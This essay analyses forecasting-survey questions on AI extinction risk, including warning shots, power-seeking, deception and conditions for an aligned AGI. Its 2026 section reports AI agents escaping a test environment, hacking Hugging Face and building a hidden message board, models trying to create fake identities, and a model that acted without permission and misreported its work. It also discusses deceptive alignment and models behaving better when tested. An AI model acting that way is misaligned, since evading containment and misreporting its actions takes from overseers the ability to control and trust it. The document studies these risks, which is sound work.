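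It is harder to see why the experts' average relative risk was below 1, meaning that the panel's agreement would slightly lower their forecasts of AI extinction. Perhaps they expected such a warning to lead to better defences against pandemics. Or they may have thought that cheap pathogens make people more likely to destroy themselves without AI, leaving less chance for AI to do it. Only five experts rated the question, so the result could also be noise.

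In the later exercise with combinations of nodes, the superforecasters said they would roughly halve their forecast if neither the pathogen judgement nor the million deaths occurred.

### AI in nuclear weapons control

A third interviewee was worried about countries that bring AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process. The question resolves as yes if any of the following happens by 2030:

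1. A serving official of a nuclear power says that the country has put an AI system into its nuclear weapons control system or launch protocol, or plans to.
2. A nuclear power's weapons controls malfunction, or one of its own weapons is launched, and a present or past member of its government blames an AI system that the government built or commissioned.
3. AI becomes a main worry of mainstream nuclear risk experts (for example, half of their relevant speeches or newsletters mention it), and US government spending on AI reaches 0.1% of GDP.

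These routes differ greatly in seriousness. The first depends on what an official says in public, so an announced plan would count even if the country later dropped it, but giving AI a role in secret would not. The second could involve an accidental nuclear launch. The third could happen even if no country had AI in its nuclear forces.

Only superforecasters rated this node, and it scored a modest 0.68%. The result may reflect the mixed criteria, because a yes could mean anything from a launch to a change in what experts write about. It may also reflect the definition of extinction, because even a forecaster who expects AI to make nuclear war more likely may think that far more than 5,000 people would survive such a war.

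### How a warning shot can raise the forecast

Will Aldred, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, was puzzled that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with the warning shot of administrative disempowerment as without it. A single person who gave the experts' average answers would show an even larger gap, raising their forecast from 17% to about 32% if the event happened and lowering it to about 8% if it didn't.

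Aldred could see why a warning shot might be bad news, since it suggests AI is more dangerous than people had thought. But he pointed out that it could also reduce the risk by persuading AI companies, governments and the public to take the danger seriously. He wasn't sure which effect would be larger, and he asked why the experts seemed so confident.

His question depends on the difference between what an event reveals and what it causes. The same difference matters if the water engineer's town considers banning garden hoses. A ban saves water, but hearing that one is coming may reasonably make the engineer more worried about the reservoir, because towns usually impose bans when water is short.

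Suppose she thinks the local climate is equally likely to be drying or stable. A ban is 60% likely if the climate is drying and 20% likely if it is stable. In either climate, a ban cuts the chance that the reservoir runs dry by a fifth.

| | Danger in a drying climate | Danger in a stable climate | Her forecast after the news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The town imposes a ban | 16% | 2% | 12.5% |
| The town imposes no ban | 20% | 2.5% | 8.3% |

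Her starting forecast is 10%, as before, and news of a ban raises it to 12.5%. Yet the danger is lower with a ban in both climates. The explanation is that a ban makes her 75% confident that the climate is drying:

$$0.75 \times 16\% + 0.25 \times 2\% = 12.5\%$$

The 75% reflects what she learns about the climate from the ban, while the drop from 20% to 16% is the ban's own effect on the danger. In this example, what she learns changes her forecast more. If the town imposed a ban whatever the climate, she would learn nothing about the climate from it, and her forecast would be 9%. If the town ruled out a ban whatever the climate, her forecast would be 11.25%. So the ban is worth having, even though news of it raises her forecast. The ban would have to cut the danger by nearly half before the news stopped raising her forecast.

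A warning shot can work the same way. An expert could expect it to lead to useful safety measures and still raise their forecast, because it would also suggest that AI is hard to control. The survey recorded only the combined result, so an average relative risk of 1.9 doesn't show whether experts expected no helpful response or one too weak to outweigh the bad news.

Aldred added that the most dangerous AI systems might be good at hiding their intentions until they are strong enough to succeed, which AI safety researchers call the "treacherous turn". If so, warning shots would not be much more common in dangerous worlds than in safe ones, so they would be weaker evidence of danger. Their protective effect would then matter more by comparison, which makes the experts' large increase more surprising.

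The Forecasting Research Institute replied with three considerations:

1. Very few experts rated each node.
2. The question was about administrative disempowerment, with no mention of deaths or property damage. Experts may think that this kind of incident wouldn't provoke a reaction that reduces the risk, or that society would find it especially hard to recover from.
3. In its adversarial collaboration, the concerned group would have lowered its forecast after "escalating warning shots" that killed many people or did great damage.

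FRI hoped that the public versions of the questions would provide more data, but few people have taken part. For *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the Metaculus forecast was 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. The same question on Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 34%, with apparently five traders. These figures are even further apart than those of the superforecasters and the experts, and neither measures how much the event would change forecasts of extinction.

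The second consideration seems the most promising, because people could come to accept a slow loss of access to money or housing as normal, but not mass deaths. A country might even regard the system as a success. People who have lost their accounts, votes or internet access would also find it hard to demand reform.

The interviewees had often specified the response to the harm. The expert behind administrative disempowerment specified an insufficient response. Another described costly deception by misaligned AI that nobody knows how to fix and few politicians care about. A third described a disaster that leads to very strong coordination between the United States, China and other countries, under a team experienced in existential risk. The question writers kept the response from this third scenario and dropped the disaster. The finished question requires an intergovernmental body on AI standards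 by 2050, with a budget of at least $20 million, both the United States and China as members, and leaders who understand the risk. For administrative disempowerment, the question writers kept the harm and dropped the response.

Aldred's question would be easier to answer if the same people had rated one disaster twice, once assuming a good response and once assuming a bad one. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on the ultimate question, makes this comparison for an AI catastrophe before 2050. It puts the probability of extinction at 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% if it isn't. The gap is in the expected direction, but apparently only two people had traded, which is far too few to count as evidence.

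The informativeness scores therefore rank events as signals to watch for, not as levers for reducing the risk. In the interviews, McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask the experts which links were causal. Persuading a panel of virologists to change its answer, for example, would change how the pathogen question resolves, but it wouldn't make any pathogen harder to create. Likewise, a government could keep the nuclear question from resolving as yes by telling its officials to say nothing.

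To find actions that would reduce the risk, forecasters would have to estimate the risk with and without each action. FRI treats this as a separate stage of its work, in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce a risk the most and what they would cost.

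## Deception and power-seeking by AI systems

Both groups rated two nodes about misbehaviour by AI systems, either of which could happen without anyone getting hurt. In one, developers try to disable a costly system after it seeks power. In the other, a system from a top AI company turns out to have behaved deceptively. Reports from 2026 describe events close to both.

### Trying to disable a system that seeks power

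The interviewee who proposed the shutdown node imagined power-seeking behaviour that leads to conflict, so that people shut the system down. AI safety researchers use "power-seeking" for a system's attempts to gain resources, influence or freedom from human control. The finished question resolves as yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own, whether by choice or because a regulator forces them. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. Before that, it must have done at least one of these things autonomously:

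- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to copy itself, or to get around its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it
- engaged in hacking or cyberattacks

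A system that seized weapons would be an emergency and would satisfy this part of the question, but so would a system that tried to talk a tester into doing it a favour, which might be only a curiosity. Almost all leading models meet the cost threshold. McCaslin and colleagues gave forecasters the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing the board game Go that cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017.

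The question writers also loosened the link between the behaviour and the shutdown. The interviewee wanted conflicts that cause a shutdown, but the question requires only that developers try to disable the system "after" it misbehaves. Companies routinely retire old models, so a literal reader could count the retirement of a model that had once tried to hack something in a test. The public version, Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, has "due to" in its full title but only "after" in its criteria.

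The node scored 1.59% with the superforecasters and 3.00% with the experts. It was the superforecasters' most robust question about 2050 or later. When McCaslin and colleagues simulated the survey with resampled answers, it outscored the other later questions in 87% of comparisons. The figure for the mass-deaths node was only 67%, because its higher average depends on one rater. The experts' result was less robust, at 47%.

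McCaslin and colleagues also compared each rater's score for a question with that rater's average score. By this measure, the shutdown node ranked first among the superforecasters and second among the experts out of the 13 questions both groups rated, and no other question ranked as high in both groups.

This is a little surprising, since the superforecasters otherwise seemed to prefer questions about concrete harms. It may be because a company loses money when it disables its own product, so a skeptic who discounts warnings from outsiders might take notice if the people who know a system best gave it up. But $5 million is a small sum for a large AI company, which could disable one version and carry on with the next.

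McCaslin and colleagues estimate that if no such shutdown happened, the experts would lower their forecast from 17% to roughly 10%, or about 0.6 times its starting value.

Only two of the 47 alignment questions that FRI collected from forecasting platforms were about power-seeking or deceptive behaviour.

### A finding of deception

A different interviewee proposed the deception node, in which a deployed AI system does something bad or deceptive that, according to a fault analysis, wasn't a mistake. This was the first step in the interviewee's longer scenario. By 2040, there are still no good ways to deal with alignment failures, but the failures aren't bad enough to stop development. By 2050, the world economy is growing enormously while people's wellbeing falls.

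The finished question resolves as yes if any one of these things happens by 2030:

1. A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers didn't intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or a regulator reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively toward its developers or deployers.
2. A system from one of these labs does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans or deceiving people about them.
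3. A top lab publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system it created engaged in deceptive behaviour, intentionally misrepresented its goals, or did something equivalent.

McCaslin and colleagues summarise the node as a finding that follows "a costly incident", but only the route with the expert panel sets a minimum cost. That minimum is low, since by their figure a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000. An inquiry need only find that the system "may have" been deceptive, and passive concealment counts. A lab's public report is enough without any damage, inquiry or deployment, and that report could be one sentence about a laboratory test.

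The two groups gave the deception node similar scores, 0.98% from the superforecasters and 0.85% from the experts, but for different reasons. The experts thought the event 66% likely, but it would barely have changed their forecasts, with an average relative risk of 1.1. The superforecasters thought it only 32% likely, but it would have changed their forecasts more, with an average relative risk of 3.2.

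An expert who gave the experts' average answers would raise their forecast from 17% to 18.7% if the event happened and lower it to 13.7% if it didn't. About two-thirds of the information this expert expects to gain comes from the possibility that no deception is found. In July 2023, then, the experts already expected a lab to find its own system deceiving people and had factored this into their forecasts, so the absence of such a finding would have changed those forecasts more.

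Expecting the event doesn't fully explain the small update, though. An event with a 66% chance can still raise a forecast by up to half, and the experts' average increase was only a tenth. Their answers imply that deception would be almost as common in futures that turn out well. The chance of the event in futures that end in extinction is the relative risk multiplied by the overall chance:

$$P(c\mid U)=1.1\times 66\%\approx 73\%$$

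If the overall chance is 66%, the chance in all other futures must be about 65%. The eight-point gap makes the event weak evidence of danger. That seems right with criteria this loose, because a company that tests its models carefully will probably find some deception whether or not the technology ends in disaster. A report of deception also shows that the tests can catch it.

As with the mass-deaths node, at least some of the largest updates among the superforecasters must have come from people who thought a deceptive system was less likely than the group did, and so would have been surprised by one. Even so, a forecast that more than triples from 0.25% only reaches 0.8%.

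### What AI companies reported from 2024 to 2026

By 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, was testing OpenAI's o1 model for deception, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai o1 model research safety alignment*. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, worried about an AI so fixed on its goal that it would treat safety measures as obstacles and try to bypass them, though he didn't expect o1 to steal from anyone.

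In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the agents had built their own message board, which researchers discovered later. Anthropic and Meta separately reported similar escapes in internal testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

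In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. These findings came from evaluations, not from an accident, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

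| Condition | Closest event by the end of September 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: an inquiry reports possible deception | OpenAI's agents escape a test and build a message board | Arguable |
| Deception: $10,000 of damage and a finding by an expert panel | The hack of Hugging Face | Not met without a panel |
| Deception: a top lab reports deceptive behaviour | OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra | Appears met |
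| Shutdown: the system cost at least $5 million | Any leading model | Almost certainly met |
| Shutdown: the system did something on the list | Hacking by OpenAI's agents | Appears met |
| Shutdown: developers try to disable that system | A pause in training, a cancelled release | Arguable, probably not met |

OpenAI's own safety chief described the problem as deception in an interview. If her statement counts, the question's criteria were met more than three years before its deadline. The objection that an interview isn't a report is weak, because the question requires only that the lab "publicly reports" the behaviour. A stronger objection is that a model which misdescribes its own actions may simply be wrong about them, but the criteria include "deceptive" behaviour as an alternative to intentional misrepresentation.

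The event the interviewee described may still not have happened. It involved a deployed system and a fault analysis that ruled out a mistake, whereas OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

Whether the event in the shutdown question has happened depends on what "disable" and "system" mean. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says it used the pause to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. The pause is hard to call an attempt to disable or destroy anything. It also covered some training for Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing, which had no part in the hack.

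OpenAI presumably stopped the escaped agents, so the event in the question has already happened if halting those running copies counts as disabling the system. It probably hasn't happened if developers must retire the underlying model, and the criteria are unclear about which is required.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI did give up a product, but acting without permission isn't clearly on the list of power-seeking behaviours, unless the model was getting around limits that its users had tried to impose. OpenAI also didn't disable the model. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep using the same base model for research.

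Developers also have milder options than destroying a system. For GPT-6 Astra, the model before the cancelled one, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that can block even internal use. Such measures could make the shutdown question less likely to resolve "yes" even if power-seeking became common, because a company that catches the behaviour early can retrain the model or limit its access.

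A third interviewee had proposed a scenario closer to the events of 2026, in which by 2030 it becomes common for AI agents trained in normal ways to take mildly power-seeking actions, such as giving deceptive answers or interfering with their operators. The question writers never finished writing a question about this scenario, so nobody rated it.

FRI posted the shutdown question on forecasting platforms but not the deception question, so no platform has resolved the deception question. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 70% in October 2024, with 12 forecasters, and the Manifold version stood at 66% in May 2025, apparently with eight traders. Both figures are higher than the study's averages of 38% for the superforecasters and 54% for the experts. The question was still open on both sites at those dates, and Manifold's conditional market was still taking forecasts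 for both answers in May 2026.

Traders on that market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, put the chance of extinction at 45% if such a shutdown happens and 13% if it doesn't. Together with a 66% chance of a shutdown, those figures imply a 34% chance of extinction, twice the experts' average. With so few traders, the market shows little except that they thought extinction was more likely if a shutdown happens.

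### Whether forecasters changed their minds as predicted

If OpenAI's statement settles the deception question, the survey answers imply that the experts should have raised their forecasts from 17% to about 19%, and the superforecasters from 0.25% to perhaps 0.8%. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying the participants again as questions resolve, starting in 2030. Nobody appears to have published such a survey since the 2026 reports, so there is no evidence yet on whether the forecasts changed.

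The closest evidence comes from an early 2024 exercise with combinations of nodes. Two superforecasters had raised their extinction forecasts about fourfold since their earlier forecasts, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues thought the increases might reflect events between the two forecasts or the effort of thinking through the scenarios. The exercise took place two years before the events of 2026, so it can't show how forecasters reacted to them.

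A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked both AI experts and superforecasters about other outcomes, including an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the probability of that at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, so these figures aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction. The survey also closed on 10 June, more than three months before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

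A repeat survey would have trouble detecting the experts' predicted change, which is less than two percentage points and rests on five people's answers. The superforecasters' predicted change is proportionally much larger, but it has another problem, which comes from the question's mix of mild and serious routes. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.25%. She would move to 0.3% if a lab reported deception in a test, and to 2.3% if a deployed system hid a harmful plan from its developers. If the question resolves as yes, she thinks there is a 75% chance that the mild version is the reason. Her forecast given a yes is then the average of the two:

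$$0.75\times 0.3\%+0.25\times 2.3\%=0.8\%$$

Her relative risk is 3.2, the same as the superforecasters' average. But if the mild version happens, she should move only to 0.3%, and anyone expecting 0.8% would wrongly conclude that she had failed to update. To test her prediction fairly, FRI would have needed to collect a separate forecast for each route in the original survey.

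## Whether alignment succeeds

The experts' top node, "no aligned AGI", has the same weakness as the deception question, which is that very different futures would all count as a yes. Their second node combines heavy spending on AI with alignment being hard and politicians paying little attention. Both nodes have a formal deadline of 2070, though the second may resolve within a few years.

### Four conditions for an aligned AGI

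The interviewee's event was simply that aligned AGI does not exist. In the question that McCaslin and colleagues made from it, the answer is yes unless at least one AI system meets all four of these conditions by 2070:

1. On an exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and accounting, it averages at least 90% and gets at least 75% in every subject.
2. On its first attempt, it solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a benchmark that requires working code.
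3. It does well on all the leading alignment tests, according to a panel of experts who also choose the tests.
4. In a representative survey of leading AI safety researchers, the median researcher is at least 75% confident that the system is "truly rather than deceptively aligned", and fewer than 10% of the researchers are less than 50% confident.

A deceptively aligned system behaves well only because good behaviour serves some other goal, such as avoiding retraining. Alignment tests alone can't rule this out, since such a system would try to pass them. The question writers presumably added the survey for this reason.

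The first two conditions, an exam and a set of programming problems, are a modest standard for AGI, because a system could pass both and still be unable to run a project for a week. They did look demanding when the question was written. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had averaged 43.9% on the exam and scored close to chance in subjects such as law. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, solved 9.66% of the programming problems in 2022 with five attempts at each.

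The fourth condition is much stricter than it looks, because a small minority of researchers can block it. If 90 out of 100 researchers were almost certain that a system was aligned and the other 10 had serious doubts, the system would fail the condition. A safe system would also fail it if nobody could find convincing evidence of its safety.

However, a single system is enough to meet the conditions, even if other companies have dangerous systems or people misuse the aligned one. This may be why an expert with the group's average answers would lower their forecast only from 17% to about 10% if an aligned AGI appeared.

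### What a yes could mean

The question resolves as yes if there is no aligned AGI in 2070. That could happen because every AGI is untrustworthy, which would be alarming, or because nobody has built an AGI at all, which would be fairly reassuring.

A yes would move the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. The superforecasters' average relative risk was 0.8, the only one below 1 among the questions they rated, while the experts' average was 1.5. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that AGI of any kind had probably not arrived.

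The table shows how this could work for one skeptic and one expert. The probability each assigns to a yes, and each one's forecast after a yes, match the group averages. The split between the last two rows is invented.

| Situation in 2070 | Skeptic: chance | Skeptic: forecast of extinction | Expert: chance | Expert: forecast of extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| An AGI has met all four conditions | 66% | 0.28% | 54% | 9.8% |
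| AGI exists, but none has met all four | 4% | 1.4% | 36% | 32% |
| No AGI exists | 30% | 0.04% | 10% | 2% |
| Either kind of yes | 34% | 0.2% | 46% | 25.5% |

This skeptic would be more than five times as worried as before about a world with only untrusted AGI. But they think a yes would probably mean no AGI, so it lowers their forecast from 0.25% to 0.2%. The expert thinks a yes would probably mean untrusted AGI, so their forecast rises.

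The superforecasters may also have had the strict survey condition in mind. Where safety researchers refuse to vouch for a system, people might also be careful with it, and that world could be safer than one where researchers are easily satisfied.

FRI put this node in the main survey because, of the questions about later dates, it looked most likely to narrow the disagreement between the two camps. Based on the average forecasts, only a "no" would narrow it. The expert in the table starts with a forecast 68 times the skeptic's. That ratio would fall to about 35 after a "no" and rise to nearly 130 after a "yes".

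Another problem is that the node partly overlaps with the ultimate question. If misaligned AI killed almost everyone in 2050, before any system had met the conditions, "no aligned AGI by 2070" would also be true. The superforecasters consider this unlikely, but for someone who expects AI to displace humans well before 2070, many of the futures that end in extinction would resolve the node "yes" almost by definition. The overlap raises the node's score without providing an earlier warning.

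The high score doesn't seem to come from one unusual answer. None of the six experts who rated the node gave an extreme relative risk, and the node outscored the other later questions in 95% of comparisons in FRI's resampling simulation.

### The capability conditions in 2026

By 2026, the first two conditions were probably no longer an obstacle. OpenAI's o1 models averaged above 90% on the 57-subject exam in 2024. Whether a system would score 75% in every subject is less certain, because mistakes in one subject's answer key could keep it below that threshold even if it knows the material.

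Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide indirect evidence about programming in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built AI agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that search the scientific literature, propose a way to train another model, train it that way and measure the result. A system that can do this should have little trouble with interview problems, though formally resolving the question would still require its score on APPS.

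If some system already passes both tests, a future with no AGI is no longer possible under the question's definition. This matters most for the skeptics. Without that future, the skeptic in the table would have an overall forecast of 0.34%, and a yes would raise it to 1.4%, making their relative risk about 4 instead of 0.8. The average that made this node look reassuring to superforecasters in 2023 may therefore be out of date, even if none of them has changed their mind about alignment.

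### Whether researchers trust today's systems

None of the leading systems has yet passed alignment tests cleanly, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its results on them. The survey condition is even harder to meet. Evidence from individual researchers suggests that many are fairly happy with current models but don't expect this to last.

evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. (evhub is the online name of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.) Asked to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would arrive at after ideal reflection, he would find it a close call and would probably pick Claude.

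A year later, in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) estimated about a 90% chance that today's systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, he put the chance of this staying true up to the first superintelligent systems at about 80%, which gives a 72% chance of both. But he believed that the existential risk from misalignment would exceed 10% even if developers only ever built systems like this, because of the rare cases where they misbehave. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with this last claim and thought most of the risk came from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals.

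Their disagreement matters for the node because a system that behaves well in all but a tiny fraction of cases might pass every test the panel chose, and researchers could still disagree about whether it was "truly" aligned. If RohanS is right, such a system could also be the main source of danger.

Some researchers are far more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. If even a tenth of the survey's respondents held this view, they could prevent a system from qualifying. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping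 the development of the most advanced AI. That shows unease about the pace of the field, but a researcher could want a slowdown and still trust a particular model.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the most detailed public case for trusting a set of advanced models. It covers three threats, which *making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

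Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did have such misalignment, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. This is higher than the risk from its summer 2025 models, which *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described as "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 report also lists ways in which the company could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as they get larger.

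METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

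The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions before publication.

For the "no aligned AGI" node, why METR agreed matters more than the fact that it did. The survey's condition requires researchers to be confident that a capable system is truly aligned. The reviewers were reassured mainly by what the models couldn't yet do, and that reassurance will weaken as models improve. Their judgement is therefore consistent with risk being low in 2026 while no system is close to meeting the survey's condition.

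### Hard alignment and an inattentive Congress

The experts' second node came from an interviewee who imagined a time when companies earn huge revenues from AI even though alignment is a serious problem. In this scenario, most economically useful systems would be dangerous, politicians would largely ignore the danger and care more about staying competitive, and more than 20% of the world's computing power would be outside the United States and Europe.

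The question writers dropped the last condition and replaced revenue with spending. The finished question resolves as yes if both of these things are true within three years of the world's first $1 trillion of spending on compute (computing power) for machine learning:

1. More than half of an expert panel "strongly agree" that alignment appears difficult and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous.
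2. In no year do mentions of AI safety, AI alignment and closely related terms in the US Congress come within 20% of the number of mentions of Covid and pandemics there in 2021.

The people who led Open Philanthropy in 2022 would nominate the panel. The foundation paid for the study and has long funded work on AI risk, so its former leaders might well choose people who already thought alignment was hard. The condition would still be hard to meet, because it requires strong agreement with a statement that combines two claims. evhub, for example, would surely accept that alignment is difficult, but he thinks well of current models and so might not strongly agree that most useful systems would be dangerous.

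The condition on Congress, by contrast, is almost too easy to meet. In 2021, the pandemic affected nearly every subject Congress discussed, from schools to the federal budget, so members could talk about AI safety every week and still fall far short of 80% of that year's mentions of Covid. A yes would therefore show that AI safety had not become a national emergency, which is a much weaker finding than a lack of political interest.

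Events in 2026 clearly showed political interest in AI risk, but probably nowhere near enough to meet the threshold. On 9 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Three weeks later, METR's president testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

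The node therefore depends mostly on the panel. Recent incidents may have made the panel more likely to agree. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community has largely treated the escapes and hacks by AI agents as a crisis for alignment, and expects the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between that community and cybersecurity specialists, so a panel with more varied backgrounds might be less united.

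### When the $1 trillion is reached

The start of the three years depends on a threshold for cumulative worldwide spending on compute, but the question doesn't define what counts as such spending. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips for AI. If all of this counts, the total has probably passed $1 trillion or soon will, but it is probably much lower if only the cost of training models counts. The same interviewee's question for 2050 uses a narrow measure of this kind for part of its criteria, the estimated cost of training up to 50 of the most notable models.

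On the broad measure, the three years could end around 2029 or 2030, four decades before the formal deadline. That early an end would make the node far more useful than its date suggests. It would also complicate the finding that experts learn more from later questions, because one of their two best "2070" questions might be about this decade.

### Why the average score is high

The experts gave the node a 19% chance and an average relative risk of 4.2, the highest for any question they rated. Someone who gave exactly these answers and started with a 17% forecast would raise it to 71% if the event happened and lower it to about 4% if it didn't, for an informativeness score of 44%. The five experts who rated the node had an average score of 10.19%, so they can't all have given answers like these.

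The node ranked second of the 13 questions by average score but eighth by standardised score, which compares each rating with the rater's own average. Its standardised score averaged −0.05 standard deviations, so its ratings were close to the raters' own averages.

The two results are compatible if one expert found the node extremely informative and the others didn't. Suppose one gave it a score of 45% and the other four gave it 1.5% each. The average would be 10.2%. Standardising limits how much the enthusiast can contribute. An expert who rated only three questions can't give any of them a standardised score above about 1.15, however extreme the raw score. If each of the other four rated the node 0.35 standard deviations below their own average, the group's standardised score would be:

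$$\frac{1.15+4\times(-0.35)}{5}=-0.05$$

These individual numbers are invented, but they reproduce both published averages. McCaslin and colleagues kept the plain average as their main result because a lone enthusiast may be right, or may represent a larger group that happened to have only one member in the sample.

The superforecasters showed the reverse pattern. Their average score for the node was only 0.54%, but it ranked second of the 13 questions by the standardised measure. So the node would change many superforecasters' forecasts slightly more than most questions would, but none by much. They also gave the event a 38% chance, twice the experts' figure. Perhaps they expected a panel chosen by Open Philanthropy's former leaders to be worried whether or not alignment was hard, in which case they would learn little from its agreement.

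### Breakthroughs in alignment

Several interviewees described technical successes, mostly involving interpretability, research into how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. One expert proposed a "great technical alignment feat", meaning either a clever approach that avoids the alignment problem or a great advance in understanding large language models. None of the questions about these successes reached the main survey.

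| Event | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---:|---|
| Great technical alignment feat | 2027 | A panel of alignment researchers sees no substantial alignment problems in a method, even if developers scale it up; or interpretability researcher Chris Olah, or a panel he picks, puts progress at or above the 80th percentile of expectations |
| Major progress in interpretability | 2027 | Two of three: tools that meaningfully interpret the largest public language model; a top conference prize for interpreting a leading model; direct changes to a model's internals that reliably alter its behaviour as intended |
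| Exceptional progress in interpretability | 2035 | Most leaders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judge that progress reached the 90th percentile of their 2022 expectations |
| No progress in interpretability | 2050 | Anthropic's leaders report that no tools explain the parts of leading language models as well as researchers can explain older image-recognition networks |

Three of these depend on the judgement of particular people or organisations, and two measure progress against what those people expected, so an expert with low expectations could declare a success after modest progress. The alignment feat also requires very little capability, because the system need only match the best results of 2023 on one of three benchmarks, such as a set of old Atari games. A safe method for playing video games could therefore qualify if the panel believed it would stay safe at a larger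 scale.

The study tested alignment failure more thoroughly than success, partly because FRI's interviewers mostly asked for events that would raise the risk of extinction. The person who proposed the alignment feat also suggested a generation of researchers who take alignment seriously and a point where deep learning stops improving, so this was probably one of the few interviews about events that would lower the risk.

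Unlikely bad news also scores higher than unlikely good news when a forecast starts low. If an expert's forecast is 17%, a breakthrough that has a 10% chance of happening and would lower the forecast to 5% scores 1.6%. An equally likely disaster that would raise it to 51% scores 7.7%, although each event changes the forecast by a factor of three or more. A forecast near zero has little room to fall, so for a skeptic at 0.25%, even a breakthrough that ended the risk completely would score only 1.5% if it had a 10% chance of happening.

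The experts had no part in filtering questions for the main survey, so the absence of these questions doesn't show that experts would learn little from a breakthrough. No concerned expert carefully rated any question about a technical success.

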